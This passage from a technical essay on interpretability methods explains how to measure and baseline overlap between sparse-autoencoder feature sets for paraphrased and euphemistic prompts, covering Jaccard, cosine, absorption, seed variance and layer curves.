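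The two containments determine the Jaccard index (in the example, 1/J = 1/0.75 + 1/0.60 − 1 = 2, so J = 0.50), but the index does not determine the containments. Suppose a direct prompt has 10 active features and the euphemism has the same 10 plus another 10. The index is 10/20 = 0.50. It is also 0.50 if each prompt has 15 active features and they share 10. In the first case, all of the direct prompt's features remain active with the euphemism, while in the second, a third of them are replaced by others.

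*Beyond a Bag of Features* uses a one-directional measure, the share of a noun's original features that become inactive when adjectives are added before it. The experiment starts with a sentence such as "This is a shovel." and adds up to five adjectives, as in "yellow shovel". Across 200 such series, typically between 20% and 60% of the original features became inactive, and the loss grew as more adjectives were added. Because a yellow shovel is still a shovel, one might have expected the noun's original features to stay active and new ones for "yellow" to join them.

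Many of these features had also been active in an earlier layer. At the noun, about 80% of that group had scores near zero, meaning within one JumpReLU threshold of zero in either direction. Few had strongly negative scores, so the added adjective had mostly left these features too weak to pass the threshold.

If adding one compatible adjective can remove a fifth of a noun's features, then a euphemism that removes a quarter of them is not by itself evidence that the model has failed to represent the meaning.

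For real prompts, the supplement to Mei and Ma's study reports how many features became active and how many became inactive at the last token of a phrase that every version of the prompt retained. Mei and Ma also measured changes in activation strength. The table shows averages over all their prompts and SAEs.

| Change to the prompt | Jaccard index | Newly active | Newly inactive |
|---|---|---|---|
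| Irrelevant sentence added | 0.383 | 0.462 | 0.469 |
| Competing task added | 0.361 | 0.490 | 0.487 |
| Instruction about how to respond added | 0.394 | 0.453 | 0.451 |
| Format wrapper added | 0.381 | 0.496 | 0.478 |
| Punctuation changed | 0.692 | 0.198 | 0.187 |
| Word replaced | 0.776 | 0.133 | 0.133 |

The two fractions are nearly equal in every row, so new features mostly replaced old ones even when the prompt became longer. This is partly because the comparison used a single token and some of the SAEs are designed to activate a fixed average number of features.

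The last row also shows that sentences with different meanings can have a high index. In one example, Mei and Ma changed "Maya bought two tickets for the jazz concert" to "Olivia bought two tickets for the jazz concert". The new sentence makes a different claim, yet this kind of edit had the highest average index. Putting an irrelevant sentence about an office window before the original leaves the claim about Maya intact, but that kind of edit had an index of only 0.383. The Jaccard index depends on how many features changed, so it is a poor guide to whether two sentences mean the same thing unless the comparison holds other differences constant.

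### Weighted Jaccard and cosine similarity

All the measures so far treat a feature that barely passes its threshold like one that fires at ten times that strength. *A new simple and effective measure for bag-of-word inter-document similarity measurement* (2019) describes the same limitation for documents, where the plain Jaccard index counts shared words without considering their importance. A weighted version of the index uses the strengths. If a_i and b_i are the activations of feature i on the two prompts, it is

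J_w = Σ min(a_i, b_i) / Σ max(a_i, b_i)

In the example, the smaller values add up to 4 + 1 + 2 = 7 and the larger ones to 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 3 + 2 = 15, so the weighted index is 7/15 = 0.47. This is the share of total activation that the prompts have in common. It is slightly below the plain index of 0.50, mainly because f2 drops from 3 to 1, a change the plain index doesn't measure. If every active feature had a strength of 1, the two indices would be equal.

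Cosine similarity compares the two complete lists of activations, also called sparse codes, as vectors:

cos(a, b) = Σ a_i b_i / (√Σ a_i² × √Σ b_i²)

In the example, the cosine between the two lists of feature activations is (16 + 3 + 4) / (√30 × √34) = 23/31.9 = 0.72. Activations are never negative, so this cosine always lies between 0 and 1. It can differ from the cosine between the residual-stream vectors that the SAE encoded.

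Cosine similarity measures whether features fire in similar proportions. It weights strong features heavily because each shared feature contributes the product of its two activations. In the example, f1 is one of three shared features but contributes 16 of the numerator's 23. This may be desirable if the strongest features are the most important, but it also means that one strong feature for something trivial, such as the full stop, can make two unrelated prompts look alike.

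*On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026) uses this measure to compare texts with their paraphrases. Its "Semantic Persistence Score" is the average cosine similarity between the SAE codes of matching passages. The name slightly overstates what the score measures, because features for style or grammar can raise it as much as features for meaning.

Wang and colleagues calculated cosine similarity, the Jaccard index and a third measure they call recall on the same data. Recall is the sum of the second prompt's activations on the first prompt's features, divided by the first prompt's total activation. In the example, with the direct prompt first, recall is (4 + 1 + 2) / (4 + 3 + 2 + 1) = 0.70. Recall resembles containment with activation strengths taken into account, but it can exceed 1. If f1 rose to 8 on the euphemism, recall would be 11/10 = 1.1, and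 the increase would hide the loss of f4 and the weakening of f2.

Across five models and four sets of questions, Wang and colleagues found that cosine similarity was generally highest, followed by recall and then the Jaccard index. The worked example has the same order, at 0.72, 0.70 and 0.50. A cosine of 0.72 in one paper and a Jaccard index of 0.50 in another could therefore come from the same activations, so the two numbers are not directly comparable.

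### Same features or same values

"Identical activations" can mean that two prompts activate the same features, or that those features also fire at the same strength. The Jaccard index is enough to check for the first, since it is 1 only when the two sets of features match exactly. The second requires a separate measure, which I will call activation identity (not a standard term).

Activation identity is the share of common features whose strengths agree within a stated tolerance. One way to define agreement for feature i is

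|a_i − b_i| ≤ t × max(a_i, b_i)

where t is the tolerance. With t = 0.05, two strengths agree if they differ by no more than 5% of the larger one. In the example, f1 and f3 agree exactly, while f2 differs by two-thirds of its larger value. Activation identity is therefore 2/3, or 0.67.

The next table adds a second comparison, between the direct prompt's code and a copy of it with every activation doubled.

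| Measure | What it is useful for asking | Direct and euphemistic | Direct and doubled copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index | Are the same features active? | 0.50 | 1 |
| Overlap coefficient | Does one set lie inside the other? | 0.75 | 1 |
| Weighted Jaccard | How much activation is common to both? | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Cosine similarity | Are the proportions the same? | 0.72 | 1 |
| Activation identity, 5% | Do shared features have the same strength? | 0.67 | 0 |

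The doubled copy has a Jaccard index of 1 and a cosine of 1, although every active feature has a different value. A cosine of 1 requires only that the values be proportional, though it is sometimes taken to mean that they are equal.

Activation identity has the opposite weakness, because it ignores features active on only one prompt. Two sets of 20 features that share only one feature would score 1 if that feature had the same strength on both prompts. We should therefore report the number of shared features with the score. Alternatively, we can divide by the size of the union, which counts a missing feature as a disagreement and gives 2/6 = 0.33 in the worked example.

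No single tolerance is right for every comparison. Where two prompts begin with the same text, their activations should match, so differences there show how much disagreement comes from rounding. Ordinary paraphrases give a more useful standard. If the activations of shared features usually change by 20% when someone rewords a sentence, a tolerance of 5% would make nearly every pair of prompts look different. A relative tolerance is also unreliable for weak activations in a ReLU SAE, because a rise from 0.01 to 0.02 counts as a doubling but probably means nothing. Excluding activations below a minimum strength avoids this problem.

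Even complete agreement would leave open whether the original residual-stream vectors differ in whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct.

The two kinds of agreement can differ in practice. Huang and colleagues found that rare features stayed active on a paraphrase 69.0% of the time, while 73.5% of these features' total contribution to the reconstruction remained. The second figure is slightly higher, probably because the features that drop out tend to be weak. But it is an aggregate, so some features may have become stronger while others became weaker, and it can't replace checking each feature.

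### Features with different scales

Weighted Jaccard and cosine similarity compare strengths across features, which is a problem if some features always have larger activations than others. The problem can be serious, judging by Karne's figures for layer 31 of Gemma-3-27B, where the median active feature had an activation of 518 and the features' thresholds ranged from 201 to 5,198. Whenever a feature with the highest threshold is active, its activation must be at least about ten times the median.

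As an extreme example, suppose two prompts have 22 active features each and share only one, which fires at 5,198 on both. If all their other features fire at 518, the cosine similarity is 0.83, but the Jaccard index is only 1/43, or 0.02.

One remedy is to rescale each feature before comparing prompts. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) divides each feature's activations by that feature's maximum, so that all values lie between 0 and 1. The maximum depends on which texts the researcher included, however, and a single unusual passage can shrink all the other values. Mei and Ma instead divided by the feature's root mean square over a fixed collection of prompts, which is less sensitive to one extreme value. After this rescaling, they found that changes of context or format still had larger effects than small edits in all 27 SAEs. Neither method gives a reliable scale for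 a feature that hardly ever fires in the reference texts.

Activation identity doesn't need rescaling, because it compares each feature only with itself.

Using strengths doesn't solve the threshold problem either. With a JumpReLU SAE, a feature whose threshold is 339 might score 345 on the direct prompt and 335 on the euphemism. The recorded activation falls from 345 to 0, so the weighted Jaccard index counts it as a large loss, although the score changed by only 3%.

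Rescaling also can't account for features that are different but related, because all the measures above treat two features as either the same or unrelated. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes two features in one SAE for Pythia-160M, one for "they" and one for "he/she", whose decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.759. The paper uses the Jaccard index differently, to compare the tokens on which two features fire, and it was 0 for this pair. If one prompt activated only the first feature and another prompt only the second, every overlap measure here would also be 0, even though the vectors that the decoder adds for them would point in fairly similar directions.

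The same could happen with separate features for "fired" and "let go". Comparing the reconstructed vectors as well as the active sets would reveal this, but not which features caused it.

### Selective features and whole codes in matched texts

The same texts can lead to opposite conclusions depending on the choice of measure and features, as in *An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. The post is an informal, small-scale replication of earlier work, and its author reports only moderate confidence in the method and in how far the findings apply to other models.

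The study used 688 short texts in 241 matched sets. Most sets express one idea in three surface forms, such as "8-3", "Eight minus three" and "Three less than eight". Others vary the formality of a sentence, or give a phrase in Spanish, French and German. The author ran the texts through GPT-2 Small and the much larger Gemma 2 9B, and applied SAEs at four layers of each model.

The first analysis looked at "specialist" features, which fire on one kind of text and rarely on others. To find the specialists for symbolic arithmetic, for example, the author counted how many symbolic arithmetic texts and how many texts on other topics activated each feature at a strength of at least 5. The author left arithmetic in words out of the second group so that a feature for arithmetic in general could still qualify as a specialist for both forms.

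Specialists for two forms of the same topic overlapped little, with a mean Jaccard index of 0.151 in GPT-2 and 0.181 in Gemma. With five specialists per form, as in the post's illustration, these values correspond to fewer than two shared features. Six of the 19 pairs of forms in GPT-2, and seven of 19 in Gemma, had no specialist in common. The author concludes that specialists mainly detect surface form.

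The second analysis compared the whole sparse codes by cosine similarity. The post's summary table gives these averages:

| Model | Specialists, same topic (Jaccard) | Whole codes, same topic (cosine) | Whole codes, different topics (cosine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.151 | 0.503 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.181 | 0.825 | 0.695 |

In both models, texts on the same topic were clearly more similar than texts on different topics. The post's discussion of the cosine results gives different values, 0.53 and 0.14 for GPT-2 and 0.93 and 0.80 for Gemma. The gap between same-topic and different-topic texts is nearly the same in both sets of values, so the conclusion holds, but the discrepancy is a reason not to rely on the exact figures.

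Both results can hold because specialists are only a small part of the code. Suppose two texts share 20 general features, each with a strength of 10, and each text also has five specialists of its own, each with a strength of 5. The Jaccard index for the specialists is 0, while the cosine similarity of the whole codes is 2,000/2,125 ≈ 0.94. Topic can determine most of the code even if the most selective features depend on whether the text uses words or symbols.

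This explanation fits Gemma better than GPT-2. The author also compared the 20 most active features for each form, whether or not they were specialists. The overlap was 60.3% in Gemma but 18.9% in GPT-2, so even GPT-2's most active features mostly differed between forms. GPT-2's same-topic cosine of 0.503 may come from a few shared features with very high activations.

According to the post, a text activated between about 7% and 38% of the features in Gemma's dictionary, compared with about 1% for GPT-2. The Gemma figures are high, given that the Gemma 2 2B SAEs described earlier have less than 0.5% of their features active on an average token. They could come from combining tokens, or from including the token that marks the start of a text, on which these SAEs were not trained. Either would make all the texts look more alike, and might explain why texts on different topics had a cosine as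 high as 0.695. The gap between 0.825 and 0.695 is therefore more informative than either number.

The study also varied both the measure and the features compared, using the Jaccard index for specialists and cosine similarity for whole codes. *Beyond a Bag of Features* helps to separate these two changes by applying the Jaccard index to all the active features. It grouped words from classic psychology studies, such as "hawk" and "penguin" for the category of birds, by the overlap between their active features. The groups broadly matched the human categories, though slightly less well than groups based on the cosine similarity of the model's original vectors. Overlap between active features had almost no relation to finer human judgements, such as how typical a penguin is as a bird.

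The Jaccard index can thus recover broad topics when it includes all the active features, which suggests that the low values in the LessWrong study are due more to the selection of specialist features than to the index. For a euphemism, a researcher could easily get a low value from the most selective features and a high one from all the active features. It is safest to choose the measure and the features before looking at the results, and to report the Jaccard index, the set sizes and a measure based on activation strength together.

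## Baselines and other causes of high or low overlap

A Jaccard index of 0.45 between a direct prompt and its euphemistic version could be high or low, depending on what unrelated texts and ordinary paraphrases score with the same SAE, at the same layer and token position. The SAE itself can also lower the overlap by splitting one concept into several features, so that the two prompts activate different ones.

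### Overlap by uniform chance

The simplest baseline assumes that prompts activate features at random and that every feature is equally likely. Suppose a dictionary has m features and two prompts activate a and b of them. Each feature in the first set then has a probability of b/m of also being in the second. Adding this up over the a features in the first set gives the expected number of shared features:

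E|A ∩ B| = ab/m

At layer 31 of Gemma-3-27B, the texts in Karne's study had 22.4 active features on average, out of 16,384. Two random sets of that size share 22.4²/16,384 = 0.031 features on average, which gives an expected Jaccard index of about 0.0007.

Even unrelated sentences overlap far more than they would by chance. Karne compared English sentences with unrelated Russian ones and found a mean index of 0.13 across all layers. If both sets have 22.4 features, that is about five shared features, more than 150 times the number expected by chance.

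Uniform chance is therefore far too weak a baseline. Under it, two sets of this size would share five features less than once in a billion comparisons, yet unrelated sentences routinely share that many. Overlap "significantly above chance" in this sense is almost no evidence about euphemisms.

One reason for the gap is that some features are active on most texts. If feature i is active on a share p_i of texts, two independently chosen texts have Σ p_i² features in common on average. This equals the uniform result when all features are equally common, and is larger otherwise. Suppose five features are active on every text and the remaining 17.4 active features are spread evenly over the dictionary. Two unrelated texts would then share 5.02 features on average, for an index of about 0.13. Real firing rates are surely less extreme, but a few very common features could produce Karne's figure.

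Even features that seem to be about content can be common. Karne collected features whose labels described content and that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase. These features were also active on an unrelated English sentence in 21.7% of cases at layer 16 and 5.5% at layer 53. If all features were equally common, the figure would be about 0.1%.

Shared surface properties are another reason for overlap. Karne's English and Russian sentences differ in language and script, but they have similar lengths, come from the same collection of news, instructional and travel texts, and mostly end in a full stop. Two unrelated English sentences also share a language, so their overlap is probably higher than 0.13. Karne compares the index of 0.63 between English sentences and their English paraphrases only with a perfect score of 1, so we can't tell how much of it comes from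 shared meaning and how much from both texts being English.

### Baselines from real texts

The unrelated partner in the five-text design provides a better baseline. A single partner can be unusually similar to or different from the item by chance, so it helps to average over several partners for each item.

If suitable partners are hard to find, a researcher can estimate every feature's firing rate from a large sample of text and draw random sets in which common features appear more often. This baseline accounts for features that fire on nearly everything, but it treats features as independent, and real features tend to fire in groups. For example, a text about football may activate features for teams, scores and stadiums together.

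Shuffling the pairs preserves these groups. The researcher keeps every active set unchanged but pairs each direct text with the euphemistic version of a different item. With 300 items, there are 300 × 299 = 89,700 mismatched pairs, and their average overlap is the baseline. For a significance test, the researcher shuffles all the pairings 10,000 times and counts the number of times, r, that the shuffled average is at least as high as the real one. The p-value is (r + 1)/10,001.

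Overlap above a baseline of unrelated partners or shuffled pairs can still come from something other than shared meaning. "The company fired Anna last week" and "The company let Anna go last week" both mention a company and Anna, whereas unrelated or mismatched sentences usually don't share these nouns. A model that recognised the nouns but misunderstood "let go" could therefore still show more overlap than the baseline. Adding a sentence with the same nouns and a different event, such as "The company praised Anna last week", helps check for this. If the "fired" sentence overlaps as much with this sentence as with the "let go" sentence, the overlap probably comes from the company and Anna rather than the loss of a job.

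### A score between two references

The unrelated partner gives a low reference and the ordinary paraphrase a high one. We can place the euphemism between them with a rescaled score:

S = (J_pair − J_random) / (J_paraphrase − J_random)

J_pair is the average index between the direct and euphemistic texts, J_random between the direct texts and their unrelated partners, and J_paraphrase between the direct texts and their neutral paraphrases. A score of 0 means the euphemism overlaps with the direct text no more than an unrelated sentence does, and a score of 1 means it overlaps as much as a neutral paraphrase does. Scores below 0 or above 1 are possible.

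Here is an example with invented numbers for two layers.

| Layer | J_random | J_pair | J_paraphrase | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.25/0.40 = 0.63 |
| 50 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.10/0.15 = 0.67 |

The raw index is higher at layer 50, but so is the overlap between unrelated texts. Relative to the two references, the euphemism's overlap is about the same at both layers.

The score becomes unreliable when J_random and J_paraphrase are close together. With J_random at 0.20, J_pair at 0.22 and J_paraphrase at 0.24, the score is 0.50. If J_paraphrase rises by 0.01, the score drops to 0.40, and if it falls by 0.01, the score rises to 0.67. Researchers should therefore calculate the score from averages over all items rather than for each item, and omit it for layers where paraphrases overlap hardly more than unrelated texts do. They should also report the three averages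 with the score, since a score of 0.63 could come from large or small differences in overlap.

In Karne's averages, the overlap between English sentences and their Russian paraphrases exceeds its random baseline by 0.39 − 0.13 = 0.26. To express this as a share of the corresponding excess for English paraphrases, we need the overlap between unrelated English sentences, which is missing. If that were also 0.13, the share would be 0.26/0.50 = 52%. If it were 0.30, the share would be 0.26/0.33 = 79%. Translation into Russian could therefore preserve about half or about four-fifths of the overlap due to meaning.

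### Resampling items and testing many layers

These averages would change somewhat with different prompts, and a bootstrap estimates by how much. From 300 items, the researcher draws 300 at random with replacement and recalculates the averages and the score. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form a confidence interval. The five texts of each item have to stay together in every draw, because an unusual direct text affects its overlap with the other four.

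Resampling individual features makes the confidence interval too narrow because it treats them as independent observations. If 300 prompts have 22 active features each, there are 6,600 observations, but one very common feature can appear in all 300 prompts, and a prompt about medicine activates several medical features at once.

Treating cases as independent can make a confidence interval much too narrow. At layer 31, Karne's content features were active on unrelated English sentences in 18.7% of 2,236 cases. If the cases were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 17% to 20%. When Karne resampled whole features, each with all its cases, the interval ran from about 4% to 34%. Some features contribute many cases, so the 2,236 cases provide much less information than the same number of independent cases would.

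Karne resampled features there because the question was how a typical content feature behaves. For a claim about euphemisms in general, the items are the right unit to resample. If 20 items all use "let go", they should be resampled together, because they may all succeed or fail for the same reason.

A study of all 62 layers also needs a correction for multiple tests. At a 5% significance level, we would expect about three layers to show a significant difference even if no real differences existed. These false positives would probably be in adjacent layers, because each layer's residual stream contains most of the previous layer's, so they could easily look like a real stage of processing.

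The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/62 = 0.0008 for each layer. This is stricter than necessary when neighbouring layers give similar results. An alternative test relies on the fact that if euphemisms and ordinary paraphrases overlapped equally with the direct texts, their labels would be interchangeable. The researcher randomly swaps the two labels for about half of the items, making the same swaps at every layer, and records the largest average difference at any layer. After 10,000 repetitions, an observed difference is significant if it exceeds 95% of these maximums.

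The measured overlap of the highest-overlap layer tends to be too high, because the researcher picked that layer for its high value. Researchers can avoid this bias by using half of the items to choose the layer and the other half to measure its overlap.

### Feature splitting and absorption

Even with good baselines and enough prompts, two active sets can differ because of how the SAE divides a concept. In feature splitting, one feature in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) gives the example of a mathematics feature that splits into algebra, geometry and so on. It also reports a real case in a layer 0 Gemma Scope SAE, where one feature fires on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens that start with a capital "L". Separate features for "fired" and "let go" could arise in the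 same way.

Absorption is harder to notice because a general feature still exists but doesn't fire in some cases where it should. In a layer 3 SAE for Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found a feature that fires on most tokens that start with "s" but not on "short", where a feature for the word "short" fires instead. The direction of the "short" feature includes a component for starting with "s", about a fifth as large as the main feature's. But the "short" feature fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of that information to the reconstruction.

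Chanin and colleagues tested whether the model uses the "starts with s" component of the "short" feature's direction by asking the model for the first letter of "short". Setting the feature to zero affected the answer much more than removing any other feature. When they first removed the component from the feature's direction, setting the feature to zero no longer had a significant effect.

The sparsity loss explains why an SAE learns such an arrangement. Suppose that "starts with s" and "short" have perpendicular directions of length 1 and that a token has both properties with strength 1. With a separate feature for each, both activations are 1 and their sum is 2. A single feature that points halfway between the two directions reconstructs the same vector with an activation of √2 (about 1.41). Both reconstructions are perfect, but the single feature has a lower sparsity loss. One feature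 can cover both properties of this token because "short" always starts with "s", so the word's direction never occurs without the letter's.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data made from four known features. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one specific feature fired only together with a more general one, the SAE learned a version of the general feature that was inactive whenever the specific one was active.

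In the same way, a specific feature for "fired" could absorb a general feature for losing a job, so the general feature would be active only on "let go". The reconstructions for "fired" and "let go" would both still include the direction for job loss.

A linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activations, can reveal such cases. For example, a researcher might train one to separate sentences about job loss from other sentences. If the probe detects job loss in both prompts but the general feature is active in only one, the other prompt probably activates a feature that has absorbed the general one. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the width or L0 didn't eliminate it.

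Karne's results give a rough idea of how often a content feature is missing after a simple rewording. Features active on both an English sentence and the Russian translation of its paraphrase were inactive on the English paraphrase in 14.8% of cases at layer 16, 9.2% at layer 31 and 7.3% at layer 53. These rates include every cause, not only absorption. They probably underestimate the rate for features in general, because Karne selected features that were also active on the Russian translation.

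### Different seeds and training data

Which concepts get their own feature also depends on the random seed used to initialise the SAE. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the same MLP of Pythia-160M, a small open language model, using the same data in the same order. They then paired the features one to one and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the encoder and decoder directions. They found that 42% of the features were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

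Some of the remaining features were interpretable. One SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the feature's label predicted its activity well. The other SAE had no similar feature. Even with nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) reported higher overlap in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 and checked how often each feature had a close match in the others. A feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs on average, but most features reappeared either in nearly all of them or in almost none. The 75% isn't directly comparable with the 42%, because they compared only decoder directions and used a different model and a smaller dictionary.

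The unstable features in GPT-2 were mostly minor. They fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable features. Removing them also affected the reconstruction much less than removing stable features, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable ones. Automatic explanations mentioned substrings (pieces of words) for 38.9% of unstable features and 11.3% of stable ones. Features for phrases and broader meanings were more often stable, which is encouraging for comparisons of meaning.

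As a group, the unstable features also covered much the same part of the activation space in every SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that the SAEs often represent the same information with different sets of directions. Two prompts might therefore activate the same feature in one SAE but different, related features in another, even though the model hasn't changed.

The amount of training data also affects overlap. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with a reference SAE trained on activations from 500 million tokens. Only 2% of features had a strict match in the reference SAE after training on 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million tokens, so an SAE's features may still change with more training even when its reconstruction error is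 low.

*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) reports a similar dependence for SAEs with different seeds. When the SAEs were trained on about 200 million activations, 19.8% of the features had a match with a cosine similarity above 0.9, but almost none did when the SAEs were trained with many passes over just 12,288 activations. Very large activations can also reduce agreement between seeds, as *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* found for crosscoders.

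A comparison of two prompts with one SAE can still be valid, but a bootstrap over prompts doesn't capture the variation between SAEs. The best check is to repeat the comparison with SAEs trained with several seeds. If only one seed is available, SAEs with other widths or L0 values are a partial substitute.

### Width and L0

Changing an SAE's width or L0 can shift every overlap score. When Karne replaced SAEs of 16,384 features with ones of 262,000, all the overlaps fell, but their ranking and their pattern across layers barely changed. Chance overlap can't explain the fall, because features chosen uniformly at random would overlap by less than 0.001 at either width. Karne attributes the fall to sparser activation in the wider dictionary, and feature splitting may also contribute.

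SAEs with a higher L0 produced larger and noisier active sets in Karne's study, again without changing the order of the comparisons. With Llama-3.1-8B and the Llama Scope SAEs, the same Serbian sentences in Latin and Cyrillic script had a mean index of 0.48, compared with 0.73 for Gemma-3-27B. The SAEs differ in width, L0 and training method, so we can't conclude from these values that Llama is more sensitive to script. The rescaled score helps with such comparisons because a change of SAE affects the pair and both references, though not necessarily in proportion.

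L0 also affects the kind of errors features make. Chanin and colleagues found that first-letter features in low-L0 SAEs rarely fired on the wrong tokens but missed many of the right ones, while those in high-L0 SAEs did the opposite. The most accurate features came from SAEs with an L0 of about 25–50 in the first half of Gemma 2 2B and 50–100 in the second half. Karne's main SAEs, for a different model, have an L0 of 10–20. If the same pattern applies, these SAEs may miss features that two prompts should share. A high L0 may instead make unrelated prompts look alike. When both low-L0 and high-L0 SAEs are available, conclusions that hold for both are the safest.

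### Best matches without a baseline

Comparisons between features need a baseline as much as comparisons between prompts do. In *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026) asked whether two kinds of language model learn the same features. They compared Pythia-70m, a transformer, with Mamba-130m, which compresses the earlier text into a fixed-size memory instead of using attention. They ran both models on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia and recorded which tokens activated each SAE feature. For each of Mamba's 12,288 features, they then found the Pythia feature whose set of activating tokens had the highest Jaccard index with that of the Mamba feature.

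The best matches ranged from 0.234 to 0.411. Nagaraj and colleagues called a feature "aligned" if its best match was above 0.35, and 12,285 features (99.98%) met that threshold. They present this as preliminary support for the hypothesis that different models learn the same concepts.

But they chose the threshold after seeing the range of scores, and an index of 0.35 isn't obviously high. Two features that each fire at random on half of all tokens have an expected index of about 0.33. A feature that fires on 40% of tokens scores 0.40 with any feature that is always active. Common features could therefore reach this range without representing the same concept. This can't explain every match, since at least one of the Mamba features seems to fire only on the "External links" headings of Wikipedia articles. Still, it is strange that nearly all the features scored between 0.35 and 0.41, with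 none close to a perfect match.

Nagaraj and colleagues acknowledge that they had no baseline distribution and that the difference in dictionary size (12,288 features against 32,768) is a confounder. They suggest random pairs of features as a future baseline, but random pairs would be too lenient because each reported score is the best of 32,768 candidates. A fairer baseline would shift one model's activations by a random number of tokens and repeat the search for the best match. The shift preserves how often each feature fires but breaks any link between the two models' features.

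*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) shows how much such baselines can change the interpretation. It introduces a compact SAE whose feature directions each use only a few entries of the residual-stream vector. With seven entries per feature, 85% of the features had no match above 0.1 in ordinary SAEs, again measured by the tokens on which features fire. This suggests that the compact SAE had found something almost entirely new.

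Mendoza-Smith added two baselines. In the first, random sets of tokens with the same firing rates as the features had no match in 97% of cases, so the compact SAE's features overlapped with the ordinary ones more than chance would predict. The second compared two ordinary SAEs with different seeds, and 68% of the features had no match. Only the 17-percentage-point difference between this and the compact SAE's 85% is therefore evidence that the compact design changes the features. The 68% may be unusually high, because these SAEs were trained on only 200,000 tokens.

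### Sets with only a few features

Low overlap can also be meaningless when the sets are very small. Suppose a researcher selects the features with the strongest effect on refusal at one layer, and does the same for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. The researcher finds eight features for refusal and three for sycophancy, with none in common. Sets this small are not enough to conclude that the two behaviours are separate in the model.

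Three sycophancy features are too few to show that sycophancy and refusal use separate features. If each one independently had a 30% chance of also being a refusal feature, the chance of no overlap would still be 0.7³ = 34%. Comparing against features drawn uniformly at random doesn't help either, because any two sets of this size would be expected to have almost no overlap. At a layer where only one behaviour has features that pass the selection, zero overlap is guaranteed. Where neither does, the Jaccard index is undefined, as Mei and Ma note.

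The rule for selecting features can also affect the measured overlap. Mei and Ma used two rules to select the features that responded most to a change in the prompt. The two selections had an average Jaccard index of only 0.698, although the model, the SAE and the change were the same. Some of the difference between refusal and sycophancy features could likewise come from the selection rule.

A better reference is the overlap within one behaviour. The researcher can split the refusal prompts in half, select features separately from each half, and compare the selections. If the two halves share only a third of their features, finding none in common between refusal and sycophancy is much less surprising. That finding is more informative if the halves share nearly all their features, though a dictionary that splits one mechanism into several features could still hide a connection between the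 two behaviours.

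## Overlap across depth and what convergence means

With an overlap measure and suitable baselines, a researcher can look for the layers where a direct prompt and its euphemistic version activate the most similar features. A layer curve plots the overlap at every layer.

### Building a layer curve

The researcher encodes both prompts' residual-stream vectors at one layer with the SAE for that layer, calculates the overlap, and repeats this at every other layer with that layer's own SAE. Averaging over all the pairs gives one score per layer, J_pair(ℓ). The same steps with unrelated partners give J_random(ℓ), and the difference is the excess overlap:

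E(ℓ) = J_pair(ℓ) − J_random(ℓ)

The curve plots an overlap score for each layer, and each layer has its own dictionary. The prompts can therefore have an overlap of 0.50 at both layer 10 and layer 30 while sharing different features at each. For example, they might share features for company names at layer 10 and features for job loss at layer 30.

### Three uses of "convergence"

Researchers often describe a rising curve as convergence, but they use the word in at least three ways.

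In this section, unless otherwise noted, convergence means that the representations of two prompts in one model become more similar with depth. Similarity is measured within each layer and relative to a baseline.

Two models converge when they learn similar features. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) tests a version of the universality hypothesis, the idea that different models converge towards similar representations of concepts.

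A training run has converged when further training hardly lowers the loss. SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B with different amounts of data suggest that an SAE's features can keep changing after its reconstruction has almost stopped improving.

None of these kinds of convergence implies the others. A fully trained model could represent two prompts differently at every layer, and two models could learn the same features without either one representing "let go" and "fired" similarly.

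### Summaries that can disagree

A study usually has to reduce a layer curve to one or two numbers. The invented curve below shows how much the choice matters.

| Layer | Direct and euphemistic | Unrelated texts | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| 30 | 0.52 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| 40 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
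| 60 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

Four common-sense summaries of the excess lead to four different conclusions:

- **Slope.** The best-fitting straight line falls by 0.02 every ten layers, so the prompts seem to diverge.
- **First layer above a preset margin.** With a margin of 0.20, this is layer 0, so the prompts seem to be alike from the start.
- **Peak height.** The excess reaches 0.40 at layer 30, so the prompts seem to be most alike in the middle of the model.
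- **Area above the baseline.** Joining the points with straight lines gives an area of 13.6, or an average excess of 0.23 over the 60 layers. A flat curve at 0.23 would have the same area, so this number contains no information about change with depth.

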